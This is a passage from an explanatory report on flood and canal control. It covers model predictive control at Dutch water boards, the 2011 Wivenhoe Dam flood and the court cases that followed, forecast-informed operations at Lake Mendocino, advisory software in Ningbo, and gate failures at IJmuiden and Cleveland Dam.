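O_k(t) is the outflow the new plan schedules for time t, and O_k₋₁(t) is the outflow the previous plan scheduled for the same time. The weight w(t) can be greater for the next few hours than for later ones, because people have less time to adjust to an early change. Another penalty applies each time a spillway gate opens or closes. A third applies to plans that fill the reservoir almost to its flood level, which operators avoid to leave room for an unexpected storm.

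In the canal example, a large enough penalty on changes to the plan would have kept the pumps running through the brief drop in the forecast. But if the rain really had weakened, the same penalty would have delayed the response, and the canal would have lost water unnecessarily. Someone has to set the penalty by deciding how much to favor a steady plan over a quick response.

Koo and colleagues tested their method, which adjusts the weights as a flood develops, on past floods at the Daecheong reservoir in South Korea. The weights change because operators may care more about saving water at one moment and about a high reservoir at another. In the simulations, the method performed better than MPC with fixed weights. Its aims come from the first author's experience of operating reservoirs, which makes them more realistic than many researchers' aims, but the experiment did not test whether other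 operators would accept the plans. Operators would also have to follow the automatic changes in the weights.

The calculation took about ten minutes. In *Flood control of reservoir systems* (Koo, Moradvandi and colleagues, 2025), two versions that learned from earlier results took less than a second. However, the one that replaced optimisation with a neural network changed its schedules often and broke constraints in floods unlike those in its training data.

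### Field staff who carry out the commands

On some canals, automating the gates is too expensive, so people have to move them. The Dez Main Canal in Iran is more than 40 kilometres long and has 13 sections separated by hand-operated gates. *Predictive control of a human-in-the-loop network system considering operator comfort requirements* (Sadowska, Maestre and colleagues, 2023) describes an MPC system that directs field staff along such a canal. It builds on earlier work, including *Human-in-the-loop model predictive control of an irrigation canal* (van Overloop, Maestre and colleagues, 2015).

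A staff member measures the water level at a gate and sends it to the controller from a mobile device. The controller replies with the change to make, the time to make it and the next place to visit. Its basic cost function penalises two things:

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

Here x contains the differences between the actual and desired water levels, u the changes at the gates, and Q and R the weights. With one level and one gate, this is a weighted sum of the squared level error and the squared gate change, added up over time.

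The controller has no fixed gauges, so its estimate of conditions in a section becomes less certain the longer that section goes without a visit. Sadowska and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows with the time since the last visit. The plan also accounts for fuel, stressful roads and the need for breaks. In a simulation of the Dez canal, the method met the operating aims better than earlier versions and was better for the staff, but it needed more computing power.

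In this system, a person takes the measurements and moves the gates by hand, but the controller decides how to move them. Calling this "human in the loop" may wrongly suggest that the person checks the controller's decisions. Someone at the gate could still notice a jam or a faulty gauge that a distant operator might miss. But they cannot easily tell whether an odd-looking command is a mistake, because it may make sense for the canal as a whole.

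Sadowska and colleagues mention another design in which the controller offers several acceptable actions and the person chooses among them. This gives the person more responsibility but keeps the choice within limits the controller has calculated. Irrigation canals respond slowly, which leaves time to travel between gates. In a flood there might be too little time, and the roads could be under water.

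### Why MPC remains uncommon

Operators have been slow to adopt optimisation for flood control, even though the basic method resembles what they already do, which is to plan from the latest forecast, carry out the first part of the plan and revise the rest. Koo and colleagues attribute the slow adoption to a gap between researchers' assumptions and practical needs. They cite a 2020 survey of water companies in England and Wales, which found that operators hesitated to use optimisation programs because their decisions involved too many considerations to fit into one.

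Castelletti and colleagues criticise MPC research for neglecting conflicting aims. They also note that few studies compare MPC systematically with other methods, examine how uncertainty affects it, or test different forecasts and horizons. A water board that already has workable pumping rules may therefore find it hard to judge what MPC would add. The 7 to 35% saving in the Noorderzijlvest pilot is useful evidence, but it comes from one water system and a comparison with one existing method.

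Van Nooijen and colleagues think that keeping any such controller in use depends mainly on whether people in the organisation understand how it reaches its settings. When the people who understand it leave, their successors will eventually ask for something else. Hoogheemraadschap Hollands Noorderkwartier, a water board north of Amsterdam, has three large pumping stations and a sluice gate on its main canals. An optimiser planning all four hour by hour for 48 hours would have to choose 192 settings at once, and it would be hard to explain any one of them to an operator.

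Their alternative ranks the possible settings instead of weighing the aims against each other. In a test on a model of that water board's canals, the sluice gate comes first, followed by the three pumping stations in a fixed order. In extreme rain, the controller can also stop the pumps that drain the polders as a last resort. The controller predicts the water level hour by hour. If the predicted level leaves its band, the controller adds the highest-ranked setting still available, as late as possible, and checks again. An operator can follow the same steps on paper.

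The ranking still requires expert judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that their procedure only approximates the best plan. They argue that operators will find it easier to understand than ordinary MPC, but they have not yet had a panel of users compare the two. An older version was used for decision support at Rijnland, the water board around Leiden, for nearly a decade, which is better evidence of acceptance than a simulation.

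De Hart writes in *Praktijkervaring Sturen op Energie bij HHNK* that Hollands Noorderkwartier has controlled its main canals automatically with a decision tree since 2010, and that the water board compared this simpler method with MPC on content, technology and management. Fixed rules are easier to trace, but each new aim, such as using cheap electricity, makes the tree larger.

### Automatic pumping at Rijnland, human decisions in a flood

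Rijnland now uses MPC to operate pumping stations directly. According to van Heeringen, the central software sends each station a desired discharge by telemetry, and the station's own computer carries it out. Van Heeringen works for Deltares, which develops the software, but Rijnland's own account also describes routine use.

Van der Zwan (2023) reports in *Slim Malen binnen Rijnland* that the water board can double the free storage in its main canals, from 2 million to 4 million cubic metres, by lowering them before extreme rain. Spread over a day, the extra 2 million equals a pumping capacity of 23 cubic metres per second, which would cost about €23 million to build. The benefit depends on a good forecast and on starting in time, whereas an extra pump would also help with unexpected rain.

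Rijnland uses one model to plan the discharge of the whole canal system every hour for the next 48 hours. It then uses four smaller models to plan the individual pumps at the main stations every 15 minutes for the next three hours, so that the pumps run more evenly and switch less often.

The water board also schedules pumping at smaller polder stations around the supply of renewable electricity. At 08:00 each day, the software plans pumping for the period from 16 to 40 hours ahead. In October 2023, Rijnland was adding hourly updates that use new forecasts and measured levels but keep as closely as possible to the pump schedule already fixed. Keeping close to that schedule is a practical form of the penalty on changes that Koo and colleagues propose.

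Van der Zwan also writes that the water-level managers prepared for the expansion by selecting suitable stations in their own areas. Rijnland planned to add the stations in groups of 10 to 20, with a coordinator to answer questions. The target was 60 stations by the end of 2023 and 110 after that. Staff had to be able to see which stations were under energy control, to avoid confusion. Van der Zwan still listed whether the water-level managers would support the system as an open question.

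People at Noorderzijlvest still make some of the most important decisions in a flood. According to the water board's 2024 presentation, its crisis organisation decides when to use the water storage areas, land that it floods deliberately to protect other places. Staff base these measures on forecast rain, although the amount, path and shape of a rainstorm are less certain further ahead. One team handles dilemmas within existing policy, and another decides when to depart from it.

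A new storage area on the Dwarsdiep, a stream in the south-west of the region, will hold about 2.7 million cubic metres of water, as much as the stream carried from 1 to 4 January 2024. If staff open such an area too early, it may be full before the peak arrives, and if they open it too late, the canals may already have overflowed. An optimiser could calculate the best moment, but the decision would still mean flooding particular fields based on an uncertain forecast.

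The water board describes its experience of high water as "chaos" in 1998, "hectic" in 2012, "tense" in 2022 and "manageable" in 2024. MPC may have contributed to this improvement. But the water board has also been working on more storage, higher embankments and larger pumping stations, and the storms were different, so it is impossible to tell from these descriptions how much the software helped.

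## Wivenhoe Dam and Lake Mendocino: engineers decide with forecasts

In January 2011, the engineers on duty at Wivenhoe Dam in Queensland had a flood model and weather forecasts, but no optimiser like those at the Dutch water boards, and they chose every release themselves under a written manual. For days they released little or no water while forecasters predicted heavy rain. They then had to release so much that the dam contributed to a flood in Brisbane. Thousands of flood victims sued, and judges had to decide whether a competent engineer must release water because of a forecast. At Lake Mendocino in California, people also make the final decision, but the manual there now states how much extra water they may keep when the forecast allows it.

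### The flood manual at Wivenhoe

Wivenhoe Dam supplies drinking water and holds back floods. Its lake holds 1,165 million cubic metres at full supply level, 67.0 metres above the Australian reference height, and can hold another 1,180 million between that level and 75.7 metres (Ford and Gardner, 2021, *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*). If the lake rises higher, a section of embankment is designed to wash away to protect the main dam, and nobody can control the water that escapes.

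The dam controls only about half of the Brisbane River's catchment. Two large tributaries, Lockyer Creek and the Bremer River, join the river below the dam. Water from the dam takes 16 hours to reach the mouth of the Bremer, near the suburb of Moggill, and another 10 hours to reach central Brisbane, according to *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the trial judgment on the flood. The engineers therefore had to time their releases around the flow from these tributaries.

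The manual ranked the safety of the dam first among the engineers' aims, followed by protecting urban areas, limiting disruption to rural life, ending the flood with a full lake, and protecting wildlife along the river. It also set out four strategies.

| Strategy | Predicted lake level | Main aim | Limit on river flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Up to 68.5 m | Keep rural bridges open | About 1,900 m³/s at the Mt Crosby bridge |
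| W2 | 68.5 to 74 m | Shift from protecting bridges to protecting the city | The natural peak, or 3,500 m³/s at Lowood and 4,000 at Moggill if lower |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 m | Protect urban areas | 4,000 m³/s at Moggill |
| W4 | Above 74 m | Protect the dam | None |

The manual required the engineers to choose a strategy by considering the actual lake level and predicting its peak with the "best forecast rainfall" available, according to extracts in Jerrard's *Advice of John Jerrard QC concerning examination of material* (2012). But another passage called for a switch to W2 or W3 if the level "reaches" 68.5 metres, which an engineer could take to mean the level on the gauge. The manual also let the engineers decide which forecast was best.

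### The January 2011 flood

The table combines times and measurements from Jerrard, Ford and Gardner, and the trial judgment.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 January, 09:00 | With the lake at 67.10 m, the engineers finish releasing water from the December floods; the forecast is 2 to 10 mm of rain in four days |
| 3 January | The Bureau of Meteorology predicts up to 150 mm in three days |
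| 6 January, 07:42 | With the lake at about 67.3 m, the duty engineer declares a new flood event |
| 7 January, 15:00 | The first gate opens and releases 50 m³/s |
| 8 January, 08:00 | The lake stands at 68.52 m |
| 9 January, 21:00 | A model run that includes forecast rain predicts a peak of 75.11 m |
| 10 January, 00:45 | Brisbane City Council warns that flood damage starts below 4,000 m³/s |
| 10 January, 08:00 | The inflow reaches a first peak of 10,095 m³/s |
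| 11 January, 08:00 | With the lake at 73.7 m, the engineers switch to W4 |
| 11 January, 13:00 | The inflow reaches a second peak of 11,561 m³/s |
| 11 January, 19:00 | The lake peaks at 74.97 m and the dam releases 7,464 m³/s |
| 12 January, about 13:30 | The river at Moggill peaks at 10,420 to 10,700 m³/s |

The duty engineer had planned to open the gates on the evening of 6 January, but he waited for high water from Lockyer Creek to pass so that a rural bridge could stay open. Until late on 9 January, releases stayed low enough to keep the last two bridges above water. After the council's warning, the engineers stopped opening the gates further for about five hours. Water from the dam made up between 39% and 51% of the peak at Moggill, according to the court's *Judgment Summary* (2019).

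The forecasts were too low. On the morning of 7 January the Bureau predicted 125 to 250 millimetres of rain for 9 to 11 January, and about 350 to 400 fell above the dams. Jerrard cites the dam owner's flood report, which states that five forecasts between 8 and 11 January underestimated the rain by an average of 225%. An underestimate cannot exceed 100%, so this presumably means that 2.25 or 3.25 times as much rain fell as the Bureau had predicted.

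Even so, the engineers had reason to worry. They estimated that about 200 millimetres of rain could raise a full lake to 74 metres, and the forecast for those three days included that amount.

### The commission of inquiry

The state government set up an inquiry while the engineers were still draining the lake. Its interim report accepted the official account that the engineers had moved from W1 to W3 at 08:00 on 8 January. In January 2012, the newspaper The Australian reported on documents that contradicted this, and the inquiry held ten more days of hearings.

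The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry's *Final report* (2012) concluded that the engineers had not complied with the manual. It found that they had to choose a strategy consciously and know which one they were using, rather than let the lake level determine it. Strategy W3 did not appear in any of the logs or situation reports written during the flood. According to one report from the evening of 8 January, the flood would require W2. The commission dated the move to W3 to about 19:00 on 9 January, 35 hours later than in the official account.

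The manual made this confusion more likely. *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)*, a case study of the flood, points out that the manual's flowchart omitted a condition stated four pages later, that the flow under W2 should not exceed the natural peaks downstream. On 8 January the dam was already releasing 940 cubic metres per second, while the natural peaks were 530 at Lowood and 770 at Moggill. The flowchart allowed engineers to choose W2, but the later text would have required them to reduce the release while the lake was rising.

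A breach of the manual does not show that the engineers made the flood worse. The commission's own consultant judged the dam's flood control close to the best possible. Larger releases on the afternoon of 9 January might have helped, but the engineers would have had to trust very uncertain forecasts.

### The 2019 judgment: the engineers had to use forecasts

Rodriguez & Sons, which owned a flooded sports shop, sued on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. It sued in New South Wales because Queensland had no class action law at the time. The defendants were Seqwater, the public body that owns the dam; SunWater, a government-owned company that provided flood management; and the State of Queensland. Each defendant employed at least one of the four engineers.

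The defendants argued that rainfall forecasts were far too uncertain to determine releases. They said engineers should calculate the inflow from rain that had already fallen, but could use forecasts to stay aware of what might be coming and to reduce releases if rain threatened the tributaries downstream. They also argued that engineers at other dams worked this way, and that the manual allowed it or the engineers had reasonably thought it did.

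Justice Beech-Jones rejected this because of what the manual required. It mentioned rainfall forecasts twelve times, and a competent engineer could not disregard the manual just because they disagreed with it. The manual dealt with uncertainty by ranking the engineers' aims, since releasing water for a storm that never came might flood a few rural bridges, but keeping those bridges open might flood a city if the storm did come.

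He also criticised the engineers for planning only 12 to 15 hours ahead, which is less time than water takes to travel from the dam to Moggill. For that period, they assumed that no more rain would fall above the dam but that some might fall below it. Both assumptions were reasons to keep the gates nearly closed. In his view, the engineers had used the wrong approach throughout, despite having helped to write the manual, so these were not honest mistakes made under pressure.

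A rough calculation shows what was at stake. Suppose the engineers had released an extra 1,000 cubic metres per second for the 48 hours before the heavy rain:

1,000 × 48 × 3,600 = 172,800,000 m³

Each metre of lake level in the flood storage holds about 136 million cubic metres on average, so the lake would have been about 1.3 metres lower. With the same releases afterwards, it would have peaked at about 73.7 metres, just below the level for W4. The extra water would have submerged the last two rural bridges.

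The Supreme Court of New South Wales held that a competent engineer had to use the four-day forecast to choose a strategy, but could reject the eight-day forecast as unreliable. If the manual's aims required it, the engineer should also lower the lake below its full supply level, but only by as much water as inflow was expected to replace under the one-day forecast. This limit protected the drinking water almost completely, because an error in the longer forecasts could not empty the lake.

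The judge accepted three simulations by the victims' expert, Ronald Christensen, who had been cross-examined for 22 days. He used one of them to decide what the negligence had caused, and in that simulation the shop stayed dry.

### The 2021 appeal: a reasonable choice was enough

Three appeal judges reversed the decision against Seqwater in September 2021. They applied section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, which makes a public authority liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. The trial judge had applied a stricter test, asking what a reasonably competent engineer would have done.

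The appeal judges distinguished four levels of conduct, quoted in Hearsay, the journal of the Bar Association of Queensland: a correct decision that may still cause harm, an error of judgement that is not unreasonable, a failure to take reasonable care, and a decision no authority could defend. Ordinary negligence law covers the third and fourth, but a public authority is liable only for the fourth.

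The judges also disagreed about how to predict the lake level. The trial judge had read the manual as requiring a prediction that assumed no releases. The appeal judges asked why an engineer would include uncertain future rain but leave out releases, which the engineer controls. On 9 January the dam was releasing about 1,400 cubic metres per second. Over a four-day forecast, that adds up to:

1,400 × 4 × 86,400 ≈ 484,000,000 m³

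This equals about 3.6 metres of lake level. An engineer who left out planned releases could predict a level of 75 metres and choose W4, although with the gates open the lake would reach only about 71.4 metres. The appeal judges warned that assuming no releases would push engineers towards the higher strategies even when the city was in no danger. An engineer who included planned releases would still have to check that the river had room for them on top of the flow from the tributaries.

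| Question | Trial judge, 2019 | Appeal judges, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Was it acceptable to stop releasing water on 2 January? | No; the catchment was wet and more rain was likely that season | Yes; the forecast was favourable and the water was Brisbane's drinking supply |
| Did the forecasts on 7 January require a switch to W3? | Yes | They supported W2 or W3, but a competent engineer did not have to choose either |
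| Did the engineers have to predict more than 74 metres on 8 and 9 January? | Yes, or else give up keeping the bridges open | The evidence did not show this once releases were included |
| Was it acceptable to delay on 10 January after the council's warning? | No; the manual's limit was 4,000 m³/s | Yes; the limit was imprecise and the council expected millions of dollars of damage |

Maurice Blackburn, the law firm that represented the flood victims, reports that the judges rejected Seqwater's ground of appeal on weather forecasts, so the appeal did not establish that engineers may ignore forecasts. An engineer who never looked at a forecast could still be in breach under the lower standard, though one who considered it and had a defensible reason for waiting probably would not be.

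Many victims would have received no compensation even if they had won. The tributaries alone would have brought about 5,800 cubic metres per second to Moggill, well above the damage limit. With the best gate settings the experts proposed, the peak would still have been about 8,300, so only owners whose property flooded above that flow could have claimed.

The High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal in April 2022. SunWater and the state had already agreed to pay A$440 million, and Seqwater's victory did not undo that settlement. The claim therefore ended differently for Seqwater than for SunWater and the state, although the engineers had worked as one team.

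### Who answers for a gate decision?

The flood victims sued the engineers' employers rather than the engineers. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work, so the trial judge had to decide whether each engineer had been negligent. He found that all four had. He found that the senior engineer, Robert Ayre, had breached his duty even while off shift, because he was still supervising. John Ruffini worked for only part of the flood, but the judge held that his decisions also helped cause the damage.

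Queensland law protected the dam's owner from civil liability for following the manual, but only if its staff acted honestly and without negligence. The defendants also relied on a rule that protects professionals who follow a practice their peers widely accept. This defence failed because the accepted practice was to follow the dam's manual.

According to Australian Emergency Law's *Flood inquiry recommends further investigation against flood engineers* (2012), the flood inquiry asked the state's Crime and Misconduct Commission to examine three of the engineers over the official flood report, other documents and their testimony. The misconduct commission hired Jerrard, a retired appeal judge, and cleared the engineers in August 2012.

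The Wivenhoe case shows why engineers should record the forecast, their chosen strategy and the reason for it at the time. The commission concluded that the official report had inferred the engineers' strategies from gate and water-level data. The trial judge later refused to believe two of the engineers on any disputed point without independent evidence. An advisory system could have saved each prediction automatically and asked engineers for a one-line reason whenever they departed from it.

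Such records can also discourage independent judgement. A lawyer can show the court the exact minute at which engineers rejected advice that later proved right, whereas engineers who accept advice that proves wrong can blame the software. Engineers who fear a lawsuit may therefore accept recommendations they doubt, which defeats the purpose of having a person decide. A court could reduce this pressure by examining engineers' reasons for accepting advice as closely as their reasons for rejecting it.

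Doing nothing also carries legal risk. The appeal judges observed that Seqwater could only turn the tap on or off, and saw no need to distinguish acts from omissions. An engineer who keeps the gates closed because a forecast is uncertain has made a decision and may have to justify it.

The lower standard gives public authorities considerable protection. Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)* concludes that it gives them more scope to defend negligence claims, though Crown Law represents the state, which benefits from that reading. The owner of a private dam would not have the same defence. If an authority can lose in court only when its decision was indefensible, the risk of having to pay damages gives it little reason to improve decisions that are merely poor, so better rules have to come from engineers and regulators.

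Seqwater has since revised the manual several times, including a major change in 2014, and no longer uses the four strategies. *The optimisation study of the operation of Wivenhoe Dam* argues that the manual still needs work to restore the principles of risk management. The case study recommends exercises in which engineers apply a manual to an invented flood, so that they find its contradictions before a real flood.

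### Keeping more water at Lake Mendocino

Operators at Lake Mendocino, a much smaller reservoir north of San Francisco, had the opposite problem of having to release water they could have kept. According to Malasavage's *Integration of FIRO and WCMs*, the US Army Corps of Engineers controls the part of the lake reserved for floodwater, above an elevation of 737.5 feet. Sonoma Water, the regional water agency, controls the supply below it. The lake reached 754 feet in spring 2017 and had fallen to 690 feet by October 2021.

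Under the old manual, the Corps had to empty the flood space after a storm to make room for the next one. It had to do this "regardless of the upcoming weather", according to Nick Malasavage of the Corps, quoted in FISHBIO's *This Northern California reservoir has pioneered a way to store more water*. If the following months were dry, the released water was lost.

Under forecast-informed reservoir operations, or FIRO, operators may keep some of this water while the forecast is dry and release it when a storm approaches. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025) sets the maximum at 11,650 acre-feet, or about 14.4 million cubic metres. The Corps' operators keep full control and decide whether to use the extra space.

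The limit also restricts how much damage a bad forecast can do. Operators who learn of a storm five days ahead can remove all the extra water by releasing 33 cubic metres per second more than flows in. With only two days' warning, they must raise that difference to 83 cubic metres per second, and the river downstream must have room for the water.

At Wivenhoe, the dispute was over whether engineers had to release water because forecasters predicted rain. Operators at Lake Mendocino keep extra water when the forecast shows no rain, and they can still decide to release it. If they don't use the extra space, the lake has at least as much room for a flood as before, though it may run short of water later.

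### From an ensemble to a recommended release

A single forecast gives one inflow figure for each day. An ensemble contains many forecasts, each based on slightly different weather, so operators can see what share of them would take the lake above a chosen level. A risk limit is the largest share allowed. Operators can set a different limit for each day ahead, usually stricter for tomorrow than for next week, because they will have more chances to correct a decision about next week.

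In an invented example, software compares 100 forecasts with the risk limits:

| Days ahead | Forecasts that exceed the level without a release | Risk limit | Must operators release water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | No |
| 5 | 18 | 10 | Yes |
| 10 | 30 | 35 | No |

On day 5, the ten wettest forecasts may exceed the level, so the release has to be large enough for the eleventh. Suppose that forecast ends 3 million cubic metres above the level:

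3,000,000 / (5 × 86,400) ≈ 6.9 m³/s

The software recommends this release, and the operator accepts, changes or rejects it. If the next day's forecasts are drier, the operator can stop the release after losing about 0.6 million cubic metres of water. With a stricter limit of 5%, the release has to cover the sixth-wettest forecast. If that forecast leaves the reservoir 5 million cubic metres too full, the recommended release rises to 11.6 cubic metres per second.

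Someone still has to choose the risk limits, just as someone has to choose the objective weights in model-predictive control, but managers can choose the limits in public, before a storm. The Wivenhoe manual left the engineers to decide how likely heavy rain had to be before they acted. A risk limit would have settled this in advance. It would also give an operator a much clearer defence than "professional judgement".

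The limits work only if the ensemble gives realistic odds. If all 100 forecasts predict too little rain, as the Bureau's did in Queensland, the chance of danger could be far above 10% even when only ten forecasts show it. An operator who followed the rule would then be taking more risk than anyone had approved.

The Corps' 2025 draft assessment of the new manual describes a simpler arrangement, in which operators base their decision on a single five-day forecast of river flow from the National Weather Service. A single forecast is easier to explain and check, but it does not show operators how uncertain it is. The fixed cap on extra water therefore has to provide much of the protection that risk limits would otherwise give.

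### Trials, savings and other dams

The Corps tested the method before changing the manual. Coleman (2019), in *The Corps approves major deviation for Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations effort*, reports that the Corps approved an early trial. The Corps allowed further departures from the old rules in the following years. Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020), in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, assessed whether the method was workable but did not cover everything the Corps required for a new manual.

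Officials marked the signing of the revised manual on 22 October 2025, according to Sonoma Water's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). The revision was the first change to the flood rules in the dam's 66 years. CW3E, a research centre at UC San Diego, helped to develop forecast-informed operations. Its *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* calls Lake Mendocino the first reservoir with a Corps manual that formally authorises the method.

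Sonoma Water says operators stored 20% more water in the first year under the new manual, roughly what 45,000 households use. The agency believes water saved in February 2020 kept the lake from running dry in October 2021. CW3E counts 130,500 acre-feet (about 161 million cubic metres) of additional water across the Russian River watershed. Lake Sonoma, where trials began in 2023, contributed about 76,000 acre-feet of this, which leaves about 54,500 for Lake Mendocino.

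Both organisations helped create the method, and Sonoma Water benefits from the extra supply. The savings are still plausible because the operators kept water that the old rules would have made them release. There is much less evidence on flood safety. The eight water years from 2019 to 2026 had only about a 15% chance of including a storm so severe that it comes once in 50 years on average, so a successful record over that period is weak evidence of how the method performs in such a storm.

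FIRO is spreading slowly to other dams. In March 2025, the Corps was updating the manuals for Oroville and New Bullards Bar, two larger Californian reservoirs, and intended to consider FIRO for both, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. By July 2026, the Corps was also screening dams across the country for FIRO, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026).

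A 2016 Corps regulation allows staff to use forecasts for planning but states that releases should follow observed conditions "to the extent practicable". At a dam with an old manual, an operator might therefore have to justify a release based on a forecast. At Wivenhoe, the trial judge faulted the engineers for not making such releases. Updating each manual would remove this uncertainty, but Malasavage describes such updates as "expensive, tedious, contentious, linear".

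### Ningbo: new advice every five minutes

In Ningbo, a city in eastern China, software recommends how much water to release before a storm and how much to keep. Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026) reports that dispatchers then adjust the releases, so the software is advisory. An AI model calculates a complete flood scenario for the Yongjiang River basin in five to ten seconds, which used to take five to ten minutes. The software combines rain forecasts with changing water levels and updates its advice every five minutes. Dispatchers can also see which of the city's 16 main flood-control reservoirs still have room.

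The faster calculation lets dispatchers compare many possible releases before choosing one, but it does not make the rain forecast more accurate. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gives no figures on how accurate the recommendations are or how often dispatchers reject them.

A dispatcher on a 12-hour shift would receive 144 recommendations, too many to check carefully or to write down a reason for accepting or rejecting each one. Managers could set thresholds in advance, so that the dispatcher has to review and record a decision only when the recommended release changes substantially or the predicted lake level crosses a limit. This would give the dispatcher time to question the few most important recommendations.

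## Gate automation failures at IJmuiden, Cleveland Dam and Braskereidfoss

At Wivenhoe, the gates worked and the dispute was over when to open them. In three more recent incidents, gates were in a dangerous position before the staff responsible understood what was happening. Seawater flowed towards Amsterdam through an open sluice at IJmuiden in November 2023. A gate at Cleveland Dam in North Vancouver released a surge that killed two people in October 2020. At Braskereidfoss in Norway, a river rose over a dam in August 2023 while the floodgates stayed mostly shut.

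None of the three failures began with a wrong forecast, and the published findings do not describe any computer using a forecast to move these gates. Staff used forecasts to plan pumping at IJmuiden and to decide who should be at the Braskereidfoss dam.

### IJmuiden: an open sluice on a rising tide

The complex at IJmuiden, on the North Sea coast, drains much of the western Netherlands through the North Sea Canal from Amsterdam. At low tide, seven gates open and water runs out by itself. STOWA's *Kennissessie boezemsysteem* (2024), slides from the Dutch water boards' research foundation, gives the normal maximum flow as 500 cubic metres per second. When the sea is higher than the canal, which normally stands about 0.40 metres below NAP, the gates have to close, and pumps can remove 270 cubic metres per second instead.

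October 2023 was very wet. On the evening of the 31st, the forecast showed the canal rising to about 0.25 metres below NAP within a day, so the regional water board started Zeeburg, a pumping station on the other side of Amsterdam. The board expected the level to settle after a discharge at IJmuiden in the early hours of 2 November.

The times in the table come from Waterschap Amstel, Gooi en Vecht's own evaluation, *Evaluatie hoogwater 2 november 2023*, and from NL Times' *Tech failure very nearly caused massive flood in Amsterdam city center* (2024).

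| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 03:52 | The control system switches to manual operation and all seven gates stay fully open |
| 05:00 | Water board staff notice an unusual rise in the canal |
| About 05:45 | Rijkswaterstaat's operators notice that the canal is about 20 cm too high |
| 06:06 | The water board contacts Rijkswaterstaat |
| 06:20 | The water board orders its field team to close the barriers around Amsterdam |
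| 07:24 | A technician at IJmuiden gets the gates closed |
| 08:10 | The water board learns the cause of the rise |
| 09:00 to 09:30 | The last barriers around Amsterdam close |

Rijkswaterstaat's operators were in a control room at Schellingwoude, about 35 kilometres from the gates. An alarm should have sounded at IJmuiden, but Waterschap Amstel, Gooi en Vecht reports that it did not. The operators could see that the water was high and that the gates would respond only to manual operation. They did not connect the two, and blamed the high water on Storm Ciarán, which hit the coast that night.

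The water board's staff had been watching the canal because the pumps at Zeeburg can shut down if the water gets too low. The forecast, which did not control the gates, had led them to expect the level to fall after the discharge. When the level instead rose by 30 centimetres in three hours, the only explanation they could think of was that the gates at IJmuiden were open.

Accounts differ on how quickly the operators reacted. According to NL Times, they acted only after someone at the water board pointed out the open gates. heise online's *Remote control failed* reports that they sent a technician as soon as they noticed the problem at about 05:45. STOWA's slides show the technician on the way at about 06:00, a few minutes before the water board's first recorded contact with Rijkswaterstaat, which fits heise online's account slightly better.

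Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie incident spuikokers Spui- en Gemaalcomplex IJmuiden 2 november 2023* (2024) contains four evaluations, including one of the technical cause and one of the direct and underlying causes. Heise online reports that the investigators suspected overdue maintenance and software changes but could not identify the exact cause. Rijkswaterstaat therefore could not be sure of preventing the same fault, and many of its changes are meant to help staff notice and correct it sooner. It moved the operators back to IJmuiden, where they can see the gates, gave them extra training, and stationed a contractor there day and night. A new light and sound alarm in the control room warns them when seawater raises the water level.

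In the latest legal assessment of the complex, from 2019, engineers treated the chance of this fault, in which the discharge gates fail to close, as negligible (Zeelenberg, 2025, *Flood Analysis of a Water System after Failure of a Spill-Lock Complex*). But these gates have to close after every discharge, far more often than a storm surge barrier does, so even a small chance of failure each time adds up.

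The complex is also old. In October 2024, the government announced a study of how to renew it (*Kennisgeving voornemen en kennisgeving participatie*, Staatscourant, 2024).

### How Amsterdam kept the water out

Amsterdam's canals are normally open to the North Sea Canal, so the seawater raised them too. The water board can close them off with two lines of locks and emergency barriers. One line faces the IJ, the water north of the old city, and the other faces the Amsterdam-Rhine Canal. Staff had last closed both lines 20 years earlier. The protocol allows six hours to close them, and this time staff took less than three.

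Staff had great difficulty pushing the doors shut against a strong current. The barriers are meant to close before the water rises, for example when a dike is about to fail. Chains broke, and so did a capstan, the winch they used to pull on them. Staff also found rotten wood and damaged concrete. Colleagues had long known that maintenance was overdue.

Between 06:40 and 07:00, the water board also decided to switch off as many polder pumps as possible to limit the water coming from the land side, and Rijkswaterstaat and the neighbouring water boards agreed to hold back their pumping for the rest of the day. Zeeburg kept pumping water out of the enclosed canals into the IJmeer, a lake to the east. These measures kept Amsterdam's water level down but left rainwater in the polders, and the closed locks stopped shipping between the city and the IJ.

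Waterschap Amstel, Gooi en Vecht credits the barriers with limiting the peak in Amsterdam's canals to 0.13 metres below NAP, but the timing suggests that the technician at IJmuiden also deserves much of the credit. At 06:00 the water stood at 0.24 metres below NAP and was rising by 7 centimetres an hour. At that rate it would have reached about 0.14 metres below NAP by 07:24, which is almost exactly the peak, and the barriers were not all closed until at least an hour and a half later. Had the gates stayed open and the water kept rising at the same rate, it would have been close to NAP by 09:00.

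After the gates had closed, water sloshed back and forth between the two main canals for much of the day, which made levels hard to predict. The barriers were still useful because their closed doors kept these waves out of the city. Outside the barriers, in the Houthavens district, the water rose a few centimetres above the window frames of some homes.

Rijkswaterstaat writes that everyone involved acted as agreed, but the water board's evaluation found that its staff departed from the alarm protocol. The people questioned for the evaluation thought that following the protocol might have delayed the closure. Half an hour before the crisis team was formally activated, an officer ordered the barriers closed. The evaluation recommends that staff dare to do this again when circumstances require it, provided they inform the emergency control room as soon as possible.

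### Cleveland Dam: a gate that opened above a busy river

Cleveland Dam holds part of Greater Vancouver's drinking water. Its spillway has a drum gate, a hollow steel gate 21 metres wide and 7 metres tall that floats on water in a chamber beneath it. Draining the chamber lowers the gate and lets the reservoir spill over it into the Capilano River. Metro Vancouver, the regional authority, controlled the gate remotely. In automatic mode, the gate moved to keep either the reservoir level or the river flow steady, according to the case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*. In wet months it moved almost continuously.

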